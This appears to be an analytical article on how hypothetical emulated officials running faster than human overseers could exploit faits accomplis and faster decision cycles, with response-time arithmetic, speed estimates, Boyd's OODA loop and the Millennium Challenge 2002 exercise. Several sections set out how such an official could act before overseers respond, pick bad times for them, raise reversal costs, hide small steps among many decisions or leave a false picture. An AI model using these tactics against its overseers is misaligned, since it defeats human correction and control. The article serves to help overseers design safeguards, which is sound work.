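# Faits accomplis and faster decision cycles as a threat to slow oversight of emulated officials

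## What an emulated official, a fait accompli and a decision cycle are

An emulated official is a hypothetical holder of public authority whose mind is a computer model of one person's brain. The model would be detailed enough to think and act as that person would. It is called an emulation, a whole brain emulation or, in popular writing, an upload. The official might control a budget, issue licences or run a laboratory, and would answer to biological humans. Its overseers are the people or bodies with authority to check, stop or reverse its acts. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

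Unlike an ordinary official, an emulated one can be sped up. An emulation is software, and as Oesterheld points out in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, moving it to a faster computer, or giving it more processor time on the same one, makes it think faster. Subjective time is time as the emulation experiences it, and the speedup factor, *s*, is the number of subjective hours that pass for each hour of clock time. At *s* = 1, the official thinks at the same speed as its overseers. At *s* = 100, it experiences a hundred days for each of theirs, and an eight-hour night gives it 33 days to think. At *s* = 1,000, the same night gives it eleven months.

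How fast an emulation could run, and at what price, is uncertain, and writers on the subject have chosen their figures more or less freely. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe a fictional emulation, Emma, who goes through about ten million subjective years of testing in just under two years of clock time. They chose that ratio, more than five million to one, for a philosophical argument about how people might mistreat such a mind, not as a forecast. Running an official faster also differs from running more copies. A hundred copies working at human speed would do a hundred days' work in a day, but each would have only that day to follow a train of thought.

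### The state of emulation research

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could imitate the diarist's style and opinions well but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. This difference matters a good deal for an official, because overseers who appoint a trusted person rely on how that person would act in new situations, where a simulation is likely to fail.

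By this standard the field is still working on small animals. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* and of the adult fruit fly brain, and whole-brain models of the fly predict some of the neural responses behind feeding and grooming. For the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex holding about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and proofreaders have fully checked 104 neurons in it. An emulation also requires knowing how the neurons behave, and no team has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution, even in the worm. Some groups have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe these as feasibility tests with simplified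 neurons, and they don't model any particular person's brain. Even running in real time at mammalian scale strains the memory of present computers and the links between processors, so a speedup factor above 1 is an assumption.

A review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick identifies measurement as the main obstacle, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* (September 2026). The review covers "digital twins", models that stay connected to a living brain and change with it. That is a stricter requirement than emulation, but the measurement problem applies to both. Electron microscopy, the method behind nearly all the detailed maps, generally needs dead, chemically fixed tissue, while scans of living people are far too coarse to show single connections. Zhang's team expects models to fill the gap with statistical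 averages from other brains. An official built that way would be partly the trusted person and partly an average of other people, and overseers would have trouble telling which part was behind a given decision.

Sources disagree about when a human brain might be emulated, though none cited here expects it soon. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay of January 2026, is among the more hopeful. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion. The essay says five years and $100 million are now possible, thanks to better microscopy, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and automated tracing. It considers it plausible that today's readers will live to see an emulated human brain, though the wait is more likely to be decades than years. The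 experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) doubted that emulations would ever arrive, pointing to large past projects that had missed their goals. They thought that if emulations did arrive, it would probably be in the distant future, after artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability), or both. They also allowed that AI could speed up the research and bring the date forward.

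### Why anyone would give an emulation authority

That last forecast is awkward for the people most interested in emulations as a safeguard, because they hoped emulations would come first. Salamon explains why in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. Emulated people are relatively well understood because they would start with human values, and many of the means of supervising them could be in place before the technology was. Their managers could test one person repeatedly from the same starting point, then place that person in a carefully limited role. Shulman adds that copies could be put through staged situations to test their loyalties. The greatest advantage is extra time. Salamon says the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader in a race towards AGI had emulations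 running a thousand times faster than people, a four-year lead would give them the equivalent of four thousand years to work out safety measures.

Other proposals choose whom to emulate more carefully. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a proposal by Eth to emulate particularly moral people, as probably the best path to safe AGI. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) is entirely about whom to emulate first. It calls for informed volunteers and for structures that can hold the emulation accountable, but doesn't explain how a slow institution could do this with a fast emulation. The emulations in these proposals are mostly researchers or supervised workers, but they could easily come to hold office. If AI systems work at machine speed, somebody has to decide which experiments go ahead and when to shut one down, and a committee that meets once a week is too slow to do this well.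 The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued similarly in *Superintelligence* (2014) that emulations running at digital speeds would be less far behind the AI systems they had to control.

The case for emulation has well-known weaknesses. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book, questions each supposed benefit. People understand human minds fairly well, but not how a modified one would behave. A copy just good enough to be economically useful might not preserve human values, and humans are often not very nice to begin with. The supposedly slower, more manageable transition that emulations would bring may not be slower. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* adds the objection that a moral person might not stay moral with such different abilities and surroundings. A workshop cited in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) judged emulation potentially the most useful contribution neuroscience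 could make to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

For overseers, though, a fast emulation is a problem even if it is exactly the person they chose. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* warns that people may be unable to reason about simulated minds running much faster than their own. Salamon's four thousand years benefit anyone who shares the emulation's aims and can rely on its judgment, but they make that judgment harder to check. An official that disagrees with its overseers, or grows impatient with them, can spend what feels like months planning an act, carrying it out and preparing for their objections while they sleep. Even a well-meaning official might do this. Many conscientious officials have gone ahead with something they were sure was right because asking would have taken too long, and a speedup of a hundred would make every wait for an answer feel a hundred times longer.

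### Conflict and first movers

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, made an early attempt to work out how emulations might destabilise politics. Their argument is theoretical and heavily hedged. On balance, they think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because computers would be slower and the effects more gradual. This is an argument for having the first emulations at a low speedup factor *s*, while institutions can still keep up.

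Much of the rest depends on computer security. If owners can enforce their rights to computing time, Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe; if computing time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to be more of a danger to relations between states. They favour open research if the computers running emulations can be secured, but think openness may make matters worse if they cannot. Security also affects oversight directly. Overseers might approve an official at *s* = 10 and plan their working day around that figure. If the official then got hold of ten times the computing power, it might run at *s* = 100, and every delay they had planned would be only a tenth as effective as they thought.

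The paper also discusses conflict in which at least one side is emulated. Malicious software could erase an emulation and leave its hardware intact for the attacker to use, which would reward whoever strikes first. Emulations might not trust one another, and might mistake a defensive precaution for preparation to attack. Human leaders might not have time to negotiate or to decide sensibly. No one has data on any of this, but the argument offers a reason why an official with no hostile aims might still hurry, which is that it may believe a rival will act if it does not.

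### Faits accomplis and decision cycles

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a limited gain taken without consent, in the expectation that the other side will let it stand. Dan Altman, a political scientist who studies how states seize territory, illustrates it with three ways to steal a wallet. A thief can use brute force to overpower the owner, use coercion to make the owner hand it over, or just grab it, which is the fait accompli. The owner hasn't agreed to anything and could still give chase or start a fight, but the thief is betting that the owner won't think the wallet is worth the trouble.

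Much of the force of a fait accompli comes from shifting the burden of decision to the victim. When a thief uses coercion, the owner can refuse, and the thief must then decide whether to carry out the threat. After a fait accompli, the thief already has the property, and the owner must choose between accepting the loss and fighting. The gain has to be limited, since a large enough loss would be worth fighting over. Salami tactics therefore use a series of faits accomplis, each too small to provoke a response, which may add up to something the victim would never have allowed all at once.

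In a decision cycle, an actor observes a situation, interprets it, decides what to do and acts, then observes the result and begins again. The best-known version is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) of John Boyd, a United States Air Force officer. Boyd thought that the side that completed the loop faster could leave its opponent responding to a situation that no longer existed.

Suppose an emulated official runs the records of a public agency, and at two in the morning it signs a ten-year contract with a new supplier and starts moving the files. The contract appears in a log at once. The official's overseers read the log at seven, take legal advice, meet, and have the transfer halted by five in the afternoon. Their response time, *R*, is the clock time from the first sign they could have seen to the moment their countermeasure takes effect. Here it is fifteen hours, because the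 clock starts with the log entry and runs while they sleep. At *s* = 100 the official has had two months to get ready for the meeting. Suppose too that at ten in the morning the old supplier, on the official's instructions, destroys the only complete copy of some of the files. That is a point of no return, after which an act cannot be undone, or can be undone only with losses the overseers will not accept. The clock time from the first visible sign to that point is the visible window, *W*. For these files it is eight hours, so overseers who need fifteen will lose them however good their judgment is.

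### Outcomes that overseers accept and outcomes that nobody can reverse

The contract and the destroyed files both fit the definition of a point of no return, but only the contract can be undone. The overseers could cancel it if they paid a penalty, brought the old supplier back and put up with some months of confusion. Together these make up the reversal cost, the cost of restoring the earlier state of affairs. The overseers may well decide that the contract is tolerable and leave it alone. This is an accepted outcome, because they remain free to cancel. The loss of the files is an irreversible outcome, because the overseers cannot recover them whatever they decide.

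Research on territorial seizures mostly concerns losses that a state could try to reverse but accepts. A state whose island was seized last week could in principle send a fleet to retake it, and scholars such as Altman try to explain why states so often do not. Their findings therefore offer some guidance on when an emulated official might expect its overseers to give way, but little on acts that cannot be undone, such as erasing an archive or publishing a secret.

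The two dangers also call for different safeguards. Where overseers might be tempted to accept an outcome, they can set up a tripwire, an arrangement in which a defined act triggers a response decided beforehand, so that the official cannot count on their reluctance to respond afterwards. A tripwire may also deter an irreversible act, but it cannot undo one. Overseers need a way to stop such an act before it takes effect, such as a hold, which is a fixed delay between the act's announcement and its taking effect. A three-day hold gives overseers three days however fast the official runs, though the official may experience it as most of a year.

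A reversible action can become a fait accompli while overseers are deciding whether to reverse it. A contract that could be cancelled for a modest penalty on the first day costs more to cancel after a month, when the old supplier has dismissed its staff and other agencies have begun to rely on the new system. An emulated official that thinks a hundred times faster than its overseers has ample time to work out which of these changes would make cancellation most expensive, and to bring those about first.

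## Measuring the time the overseers have

For each kind of act an official has the power to take, the overseers can begin by calculating *W* − *R*, the time they have to spare. If *W* is shorter than *R*, they are exposed, as the records agency's overseers were with the files, where *W* was seven hours shorter than *R*.

### Where the overseers' hours go

*R* is the total time taken by five stages: noticing the sign, understanding it, convening the people who can decide, deciding, and carrying out the decision. Suppose a city appoints an emulated official to manage its buildings, land and cash reserves, and runs it at *s* = 60, so that it experiences two months in each clock day. An entry appears in the official's log at 00:00 on Monday, and a clerk reads it six hours later. Staff need 18 hours to work out what the official has done, whether it had the authority and what the city might lose.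 Convening the oversight board takes another 24 hours. The board spends 12 hours on legal advice and argument, and its order takes 12 more to reach the bank or the contractor and take effect.

*R* = 6 + 18 + 24 + 12 + 12 = 72 hours

By then it is the end of Wednesday, and the official has had 180 days. These figures are invented, and real overseers may take minutes or months, but the example shows how much depends on the act.

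| Act | *W* | *R* | *W* − *R* | Official's subjective time during *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payment that becomes final in 2 hours | 2 hours | 72 hours | −70 hours | 5 days |
| A demolition finished in 10 hours | 10 hours | 72 hours | −62 hours | 25 days |
| A rule that takes effect after 30 days | 720 hours | 72 hours | +648 hours | nearly 5 years |

The rule gives the official by far the most time to think, and it is the only one of the three that the board can stop. The subtraction does not include the speedup factor *s*, so a human official who made the same payment would also leave the board 70 hours short. Overseers can therefore look for their exposures without waiting for agreement on *s*, estimates of which differ by a factor of hundreds.

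Timing each stage separately also shows which improvements would help. For the payment, noticing alone takes three times as long as the window, so a quicker board would make no difference. For the demolition, the 12 hours needed to carry out the board's decision would be too long even if every earlier stage were instant. A duty officer with standing power to act would remove the convening stage and cut *R* to 48 hours, which is an improvement but still too slow to save the money or the building. For acts like these, the overseers have to lengthen *W*, usually by delaying the act.

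Three mistakes make the result look better than it is. The first is to use an average for *R*. An official that can choose when to act will choose a bad time for the board, such as the start of a long holiday, when convening might take 96 hours instead of 24 and *R* would double to 144. The second is to assume that the point of no return comes at the end of the act. A building may be past saving once the roof has gone, several hours before the last wall falls, so ten hours may overstate the time available to stop the demolition. The third is to treat a surplus as safe. If the notice of the new rule lies unread for four weeks, noticing takes 672 hours, *R* becomes 738, and the board misses its one-month window to stop the rule by 18 hours.

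### What speed does not shorten

Most acts of government need some work that happens outside anybody's head. A surveyor visits the site, a buyer signs, a bank settles, and none of them works faster because the official does. The time a project takes is therefore

total time = thinking time ÷ *s* + external time.

Suppose the official wants to sell a city warehouse. At human speed the job takes 42 days: 40 days of thinking, mostly reading leases, comparing buyers and drafting terms, and two days of outside work. At *s* = 60 the thinking takes 16 hours and the whole job takes 2.67 days, which is about 16 times faster overall. At *s* = 1,000 the job would take 2.04 days, only 15 hours less than at *s* = 60. No speed could bring it below two days, because the outside work would still take that long.

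Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, speeding up one part of a job cannot make the whole job shorter than the part left alone. The essayist Gwern Branwen applies this to accelerated minds in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*. In one of his examples, Google puts its Android programmers in a room where a year passes for every day outside. They come out the next day with a year's worth of new code, but the company still has to test, review and release it to customers at the ordinary pace.

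External time is useful to overseers because external work tends to leave visible signs. If outsiders can see the warehouse survey begin, and the external work after it takes two days, then *W* is at least two days whatever the value of *s*. But speed shortens any pauses for thinking between the visible steps. A human official who needed a week after the survey to settle the terms would have given the board a week. At *s* = 60, the same pause lasts less than three hours. Overseers who measured *W* by watching human officials should measure it again, counting only the external work.

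### Where speed helps the official

The official gains most before *W* begins. Between six on Friday evening and six on Monday morning, an official at *s* = 60 has 150 days to think, and a log of its acts would not record that thinking. It could use the time to settle a contractor's terms on paper, check every permit and draft answers to every objection, so that the first thing the board sees is a demolition with ten hours left to run. Overseers can make the first visible sign appear earlier, and so lengthen *W*, by requiring the official to log its drafts and enquiries as well as its acts, but they would then have several months of drafts to read on Monday.

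Speed also helps the official reply to the overseers. If staff take two hours to write a question, the official has the equivalent of five days to anticipate it. An answer that needs 60 hours of work comes back in one hour, and may be very long. If the staff go through three rounds of this and spend six hours reading each reply, the understanding stage grows from 18 hours to 36 and *R* from 72 to 90. This can happen even if the official is honest, because a full and careful answer takes as long to read as an evasive one.

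Finally, a fast official can act more often. If a decision takes it one subjective day and needs no outside work, it can make sixty in a clock day. Each decision might be harmless and have a window that would be long enough if the staff had no others to review. But the same staff have to notice and understand all sixty, so *R* rises with every act they have not yet reached, and salami tactics become easier to miss among routine business.

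### How fast an emulation might run

An emulation needs *s* of at least 30 to get "months per day", and the published estimates fall on both sides of that. The economist Robin Hanson gives the most developed picture of fast emulations in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects a typical one to run at 1,000 times human speed, a figure he repeated in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*. He thinks the cost of running an emulation would be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed up to a million times it. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains why. An emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power, at about twice the cost, but no more memory to store its brain.

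If that is right, an hour of the official's thinking costs about the same at any speed, and slightly less at high speed, because the cost of memory is spread over more thinking. A city that could afford an official would have little reason, on cost per decision, to run it slowly. The total bill would still rise with *s*, so overseers could at least check the speed against the invoices.

The figure of 1,000 is weaker evidence than its frequent use suggests. Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap to make and compete in lightly regulated markets, and he chooses his numbers because they seem likeliest or because they are simple to reason with. Comparing how quickly transistors and neurons switch gives a much higher factor, around 25 million, but Gwern, who cites this comparison, points out that power and heat would be the real limits.

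A rough estimate from 2026 puts *s* at about 5. The program advances the model brain by a tenth of a millisecond at a time, and every chip must finish a step and exchange its results with the others before the next can begin. This allows 100 microseconds a step at human speed, 20 at *s* = 5, and less than 2 at *s* = 60. The number of chips depends mainly on memory. Storing the state of some 170 trillion synapses, including the data they need for learning, would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, the Nvidia processors that AI companies bought in large numbers from 2023, or equivalent chips. If there were 20,000, each would simulate about 4.3 million neurons and spend around 11 microseconds a step on the neurons alone. That fits within the 20 microseconds available at *s* = 5 but not the 10 available at *s* = 10. Adding chips would cost more but reduce the work each has to do. However, at *s* = 100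 a step lasts only one microsecond, which is about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and return.

The hardware would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At the middle figure of $40,000, running an emulated official continuously would cost the city about $350 million a year. Even if the official ran at five times human speed, each hour of its thinking would cost $8,000, compared with perhaps $200 for an hour of a senior human professional's time. A city would pay this only if it badly wanted one particular person's judgment.

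This estimate also deserves caution. Its author did much of the arithmetic with a language model's help and describes the results as rough, and nobody has published a test of how signals travel between so many chips in a model of this kind. The starting figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues, who estimate that a moderately detailed human emulation would need a machine on the scale of the largest AI clusters, such as xAI's Colossus. They mention a human-scale model of simplified neurons, which Lu and colleagues ran in 2024 on 14,000 processors at about 1/120 of real time. At that speed, an official would do twelve minutes of thinking in a day, so the board would have to wait for the official.

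Simulations of small brain circuits already run much faster than real time. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports that a specialised machine called neuroAIx has simulated a standard model of a patch of cortex at 20 times real time. The patch has about 77,000 neurons, though, and a human brain has more than a million times as many. The references of *Constructive community race* (2025) include work by the group that built neuroAIx, describing a communication design for a hundredfold acceleration. Large models have struggled with communication between processors. *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (2022) reported that existing methods had not solved this bottleneck above four billion neurons, about a twentieth of a human brain. Simulations have kept growing in size, and *CerebroSim* (2026)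 describes a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses.

Speed is also of little use to an official that cannot remember what it thought. Long-term learning changes the connections between neurons over hours and days. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* gives this as a reason neuroscientists want faster machines, though the speeds they want remain hard to reach for large networks. An emulation whose connections stayed fixed could not build on one subjective week's work in the next, so 180 days of preparation would help it little more than an afternoon.

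Hanson's figure and the 2026 estimate conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different hardware. Hanson assumes machines designed for emulations, perhaps a century from now, while the lower 2026 estimate assumes today's chips and the links between them. Which figure is closer for the first emulated official depends on the last obstacle to emulation. If it is computing power, the first emulations will probably run slowly. But Gwern raises the possibility that it will be scanning, in which case computers would keep improving in the meantime and the first working emulation could be fast.

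| *s* | Basis | Official's subjective time in a 72-hour response | Time to sell the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2026 estimate | 15 days | 10 days |
| 30 | One month per clock day | 90 days | 3.33 days |
| 60 | The city's official | 180 days | 2.67 days |
| 1,000 | Hanson's typical emulation | 8.2 years | 2.04 days |

The city's official is thus twelve times faster than the 2026 estimate allows, so overseers should treat its speed as an assumption about future hardware. The lower figure should not reassure them much, because at *s* = 5 the official still has a fortnight to think while the board responds, and the board is 70 hours short of the time it needs for the payment and 62 hours short for the demolition.

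### Whether the extra time is worth having

All this assumes that more time to think helps the official, which is open to doubt. In *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013), Jeff Kaufman recalls first thinking that speed would not change much, because slow thinking seldom keeps people from having good ideas. Hanson also expects faster emulations alone to add little to economic growth. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion with Anders Sandberg and others of a plan to upload researchers and run them fast, considers how far AI could speed up the uploading research itself. The participants expect the hardest steps to speed up to be building equipment, running experiments and working out what one has overlooked. One of them adds that how often a project meets such a step also matters. If researchers now get stuck on what they have overlooked a few times a week,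 automating everything else might let them reach that point, and deal with it, a few times a day.

Gwern takes the doubt seriously and looks for where it stops applying. The "hyperbolic time chamber" of the essay's title comes from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. A person who enters it lives through a year while one day passes outside, a 365-fold speedup. The chamber is surprisingly useless because nothing goes in or out, so a researcher with a broken laptop or one unanswered question may have to wait the rest of the year. People who work cut off from colleagues also pursue ideas that lead nowhere. And they age by a year, which they could have spent more comfortably at home.

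An emulation avoids most of this. It can stay in touch with the outside world, though at a speedup of 365 a web page that loads in one second takes more than six minutes of the emulation's own time. While it waits, it can work on another task or slow itself down. It can use the world's power stations, libraries and laboratories without bringing them along. It can change in ways a person cannot, and it doesn't grow old. Gwern concludes that an emulation could exploit a speedup quite effectively, and suspects that people who doubt it are picturing someone locked in the chamber.

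The argument is an analogy with no measurements behind it, but it is closely relevant to an official. The ability to switch tasks loosens the constraint of Amdahl's law, which sets a minimum time for each project but doesn't limit how many can be under way at once. While the warehouse waits for its surveyor, the official can work on thirty other sales. In the essay, the chamber's one good use, despite its drawbacks, is in competition where timing matters and one side's gain is the other's loss. A hedge fund, for example, might pay millions for a year's head start on its rivals. An official trying to get something done before its overseers can stop it is in the same kind of competition. It can win with ideas no better than those it would have had at human speed, provided they are ready before the board meets.

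Hanson expects speed to add little economic growth. But he expects managers to run fast so they can coordinate more tasks, and he thinks strong central rulers become more feasible when leaders can run faster than those they rule. Producing more goods depends on factories and materials, whereas much of a manager's or ruler's work is reading, deciding and answering people, which a faster mind can do in less time.

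Kaufman also revised his first view, writing in *The Impact of Running People on Computers* that it undersells emulation because operators can save a person at their best and run that state repeatedly on different problems. They could firmly assure some copies that a disputed claim is true and others that it is false, and see where each line of thought leads. An official with access to its own saved states could prepare for the board this way, with one copy convinced that the members will object and another convinced that they will not. Unlike a high *s*, overseers can withhold this ability without slowing the official's ordinary work, by keeping control of the saved states.

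Long preparation would not necessarily make the official's plan good. Gwern's point about blind alleys applies to an emulation that experiences 150 days over a weekend and consults nobody. By Monday it may be very confident in a mistaken plan. A colleague might have needed only five minutes to talk it out of demolishing the wrong building, but the board needs 72 hours and would not have time to stop it.

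## What acting inside an opponent's decision cycle achieves

An official that can do five months of preparation over a weekend seems able to do what military writers call getting inside an opponent's decision cycle. The phrase goes back to John Boyd, the fighter pilot behind the OODA loop. Boyd never wrote a book, but he revised his briefings for some twenty years, and Air University Press published the best-known version, from 1987, as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). Both his slides and the evidence are more complicated than the popular reading of his theory, which is that the faster side wins. On that reading, a board that needs 72 hours would have little hope against an official at *s* = 60.

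### Boyd's theory

"Patterns of Conflict", the longest of the briefings, begins with air combat. Boyd wanted a fighter that could lose and gain energy faster than its opponent while turning more tightly, so that its pilot could switch manoeuvres abruptly and choose when to fight. He generalised from this that, to win, a side should work at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better still, get inside the adversary's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

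In the city's case, the clerk observes by reading the log, and the staff orient by fitting the new facts into a picture of what is going on. The board then decides, and it acts when its order takes effect.

Boyd thought orientation mattered most, and he put it at the centre of the diagram he drew in 1995. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* lists genetic heritage, culture, past experience and new information among the things that shape it. Orientation in turn affects the other stages. People look where they expect to find something, choose among the options that their picture of events allows, and often act from habit without a separate decision. The result of an action may then confirm or contradict that picture.

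Suppose the official offers a warehouse for sale, and the board's staff take their usual 18 hours to understand the offer. Suppose also that reworking the plan takes the official two subjective days, which is 48 minutes of real time at *s* = 60. By the time the staff finish, the official has withdrawn the offer and started looking for a tenant. The staff brief the board on the sale, and the board forbids it. When the board hears about the plan to find a tenant, its staff must start again, and the official may have changed the plan once more before they are done.

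Acting inside an opponent's decision cycle creates what Boyd called a mismatch between the events the opponent observes or expects and those it has to react to. Richards (2018) quotes a similar definition, in which the faster side changes the situation more quickly than its opponent can comprehend. The effect can build up because, as Price (2023) explains in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, uncertainty and doubt slow orientation itself, so an opponent who has been wrong once may take longer the next time. Boyd hoped the adversary would become confused, overreacting to some events and underreacting to others.

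### Finishing first and leaving a false picture

Boyd's phrase covers two mechanisms that overseers should distinguish. One side may finish before the other can act, or it may leave the other with a false picture of what is happening. The difference *W* − *R* measures the first problem, which can defeat a board even when every member knows exactly what the official is doing.

A side that has plenty of time can still be defeated if it has a false picture of the situation. Boyd's associate Chuck Spinney illustrates this in *Speed versus Quickness* (2015) with two adversaries, A and B. B has the faster decision cycle, but A spends months persuading B that an attack will come at one place, checks that B believes it, and then attacks somewhere else. B reacts at once and rushes the wrong way. Spinney was thinking of the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies convinced the German high command that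 the invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais, and could confirm from decoded German messages that the deception was working. German units were quicker than Allied ones at the tactical level, but the Germans held back their armoured reserves long enough for the Allies to secure a beachhead.

Both mechanisms operated in the Manchurian campaign of August 1945, which Richards describes on the same website. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan an hour before midnight and invaded just after midnight, too soon for any army to prepare a defence. The Soviets had also spent about three months moving troops across Siberia, while the Japanese estimated that an attack was unlikely before the following spring. If the Japanese had interpreted the build-up correctly, they could have had weeks to prepare.

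Overseers would notice different things in the two cases. When an official finishes first, the overseers' reports are accurate and their orders sensible, but the orders arrive too late. Timestamps are enough to show the problem, and the overseers' staff will probably complain that they knew what to do but couldn't do it soon enough.

Overseers who have a false picture of events don't notice any delay. The staff meet their deadlines, the reports agree with one another, and the official answers questions promptly. The first sign of trouble may come from outside, when a tenant or a bank mentions something that doesn't match the reports. Board members then disagree about what has happened, and may halt harmless work while letting the important act go ahead.

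A false picture also adds hours to *R*. Suppose the board has taken 60 hours to reach a decision when it learns that its staff have misunderstood the act. The board is already convened, but the staff need another 18 hours to understand the act, the board 12 to decide and the order 12 to take effect. *R* is now 102 hours. Shorter procedures would reduce the delay, but they would also bring the mistaken order sooner. The board needs a source of information that does not depend on the official, even if the official is honest, because overseers can easily form a false picture of someone who makes sixty decisions a day.

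### The evidence for the theory

Boyd supported the idea of getting inside an adversary's cycle with three examples on a single slide: Germany's defeat of France in 1940, the success of American F-86 fighters against the MiG-15 in Korea, and an Israeli raid of 1976, which Slightly East of New (2017) identifies as the rescue of hostages at Entebbe in Uganda. The winners moved quickly in all three, but they also had other advantages, including surprise, and three victories cannot show how often the quicker side loses.

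Boyd's historical work has this weakness throughout. His editor, Grant Hammond, writes that Boyd read backwards through military history looking for what successful commanders had in common. A historian testing the theory would choose the battles before looking up who won. Greenwood and Hoffman, who admire Boyd, accept in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* that his choice of cases showed some bias, but they reject a harsher critic's charge that he read history fraudulently.

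One of Boyd's slides lists twelve successful blitzkrieg campaigns and five unsuccessful ones. All five failures were German offensives between 1941 and 1945, by an army that had won with similar methods shortly before. Tempo may have helped that army win its earlier campaigns, but it was clearly not enough to guarantee victory.

The British military analyst Jim Storr goes further and denies that forces work in such loops at all, which would mean that an enemy has no cycle to get inside. A division, he points out, takes about 24 hours to carry out an operation and at least 12 to plan one, so its cycle should last 36 hours or more. Divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster because they observed, oriented and acted all the time, and made decisions now and then.

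Storr's objection is useful to overseers, because their total of 72 hours is based on each stage waiting for the one before. If the board begins convening as soon as the clerk reads the log, while the staff are still working out what the entry means, *R* falls from 72 hours to 54. That is still much too slow for the payment or the demolition, but the only drawback is a few unnecessary meetings.

In October 2011 Kevin Benson and Steven Rotkoff, both retired United States Army colonels, proposed dropping the model in "Goodbye, OODA Loop". They thought it too simple to describe how groups decide, and in particular what is contributed by a red team, a group that a commander assigns to argue against the prevailing view. Dave Lyle, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, replied in *Looped back in* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). He argued that they were right about the familiar circle of four steps, but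 that in Boyd's own diagram the stages overlap, an action can test an uncertain picture, and a red team fits obviously into orientation. Lyle also thought that much of the American defence establishment had learned the wrong version and become preoccupied with speed.

Boyd's other defenders say much the same. INFORMS (2010) calls "the shorter OODA loop always wins" an oversimplification, and Hammond complains in the foreword to Brown and Osinga (2025), *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, that the loop is widely misread as a matter of speeding up. In this view Boyd cared about better orientation and relative tempo, which a side can gain by slowing its opponent down or by waiting for the right moment, as insurgents often do. Alastair Luft, a Canadian officer, argues in The Strategy Bridge's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* that if orientation is wrong, speed only brings the wrong decision sooner.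 One of his examples is General MacArthur's rapid advance into North Korea in 1950, which drew China into the war and led to a series of defeats.

The defenders are right that the simple version misrepresents Boyd, though he gave people good reason to believe it. His slides recommend a faster tempo, and according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* he was still describing the loop as four steps in a line in 1989. The richer defence is also nearly circular. In Spinney's example, the slow side has the "quicker" loop because it controls the pace of events. If controlling events makes a side quicker, the winner will nearly always count as the quicker side, and no battle could be evidence against the theory. Overseers would do better to ask how many hours they needed and whether they understood what was going on, since both questions can have awkward answers.

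### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the United States Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that combined live forces with computer simulation. An American force, Blue, faced a regional enemy, Red, in a scenario set in 2007. The command wanted to assess rapid decisive operations, a concept in which better information would help commanders win quickly. Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) recalls that the command's head, General William Kernan, promised reporters free play in which Red could win.

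Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. His own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), is the fullest account of what happened. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the Pentagon declassified part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher asked for it. The Archive puts the cost of the exercise at $250 million.

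Van Riper expected Blue to intercept electronic communications, so Red sent its most sensitive messages by courier. Couriers were slower, but Red's commanders needed few messages because they worked from general instructions and knew one another well enough to fill in the rest. Van Riper described this as being "in command" of his forces while they operated outside his direct control.

On 25 July Blue's coalition issued a declaration with eight conditions, which Red had to meet by 10:00 Eastern time on 27 July. Van Riper expected Blue to attack at that hour. He had tried twice to open talks, without success. On 26 July Red rehearsed its attack over land, with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and saw no reaction from Blue. Early the next morning a second group of Blue's amphibious ships, which carry landing troops, came through the straits, and Red struck. Three hours before the deadline,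 Blue was already shooting down Red missiles.

Red clearly won the opening round, but the size of the victory is in dispute. According to the website OODA Loop, the target was a fleet of 16 warships and amphibious vessels. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed the damage and listed major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses. The simulation then turned out to have a fault that had prevented Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, so he removed every hit by those missiles, which saved one cruiser. The control group that ran the exercise ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. In Van Riper's account, the group based its figures on the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

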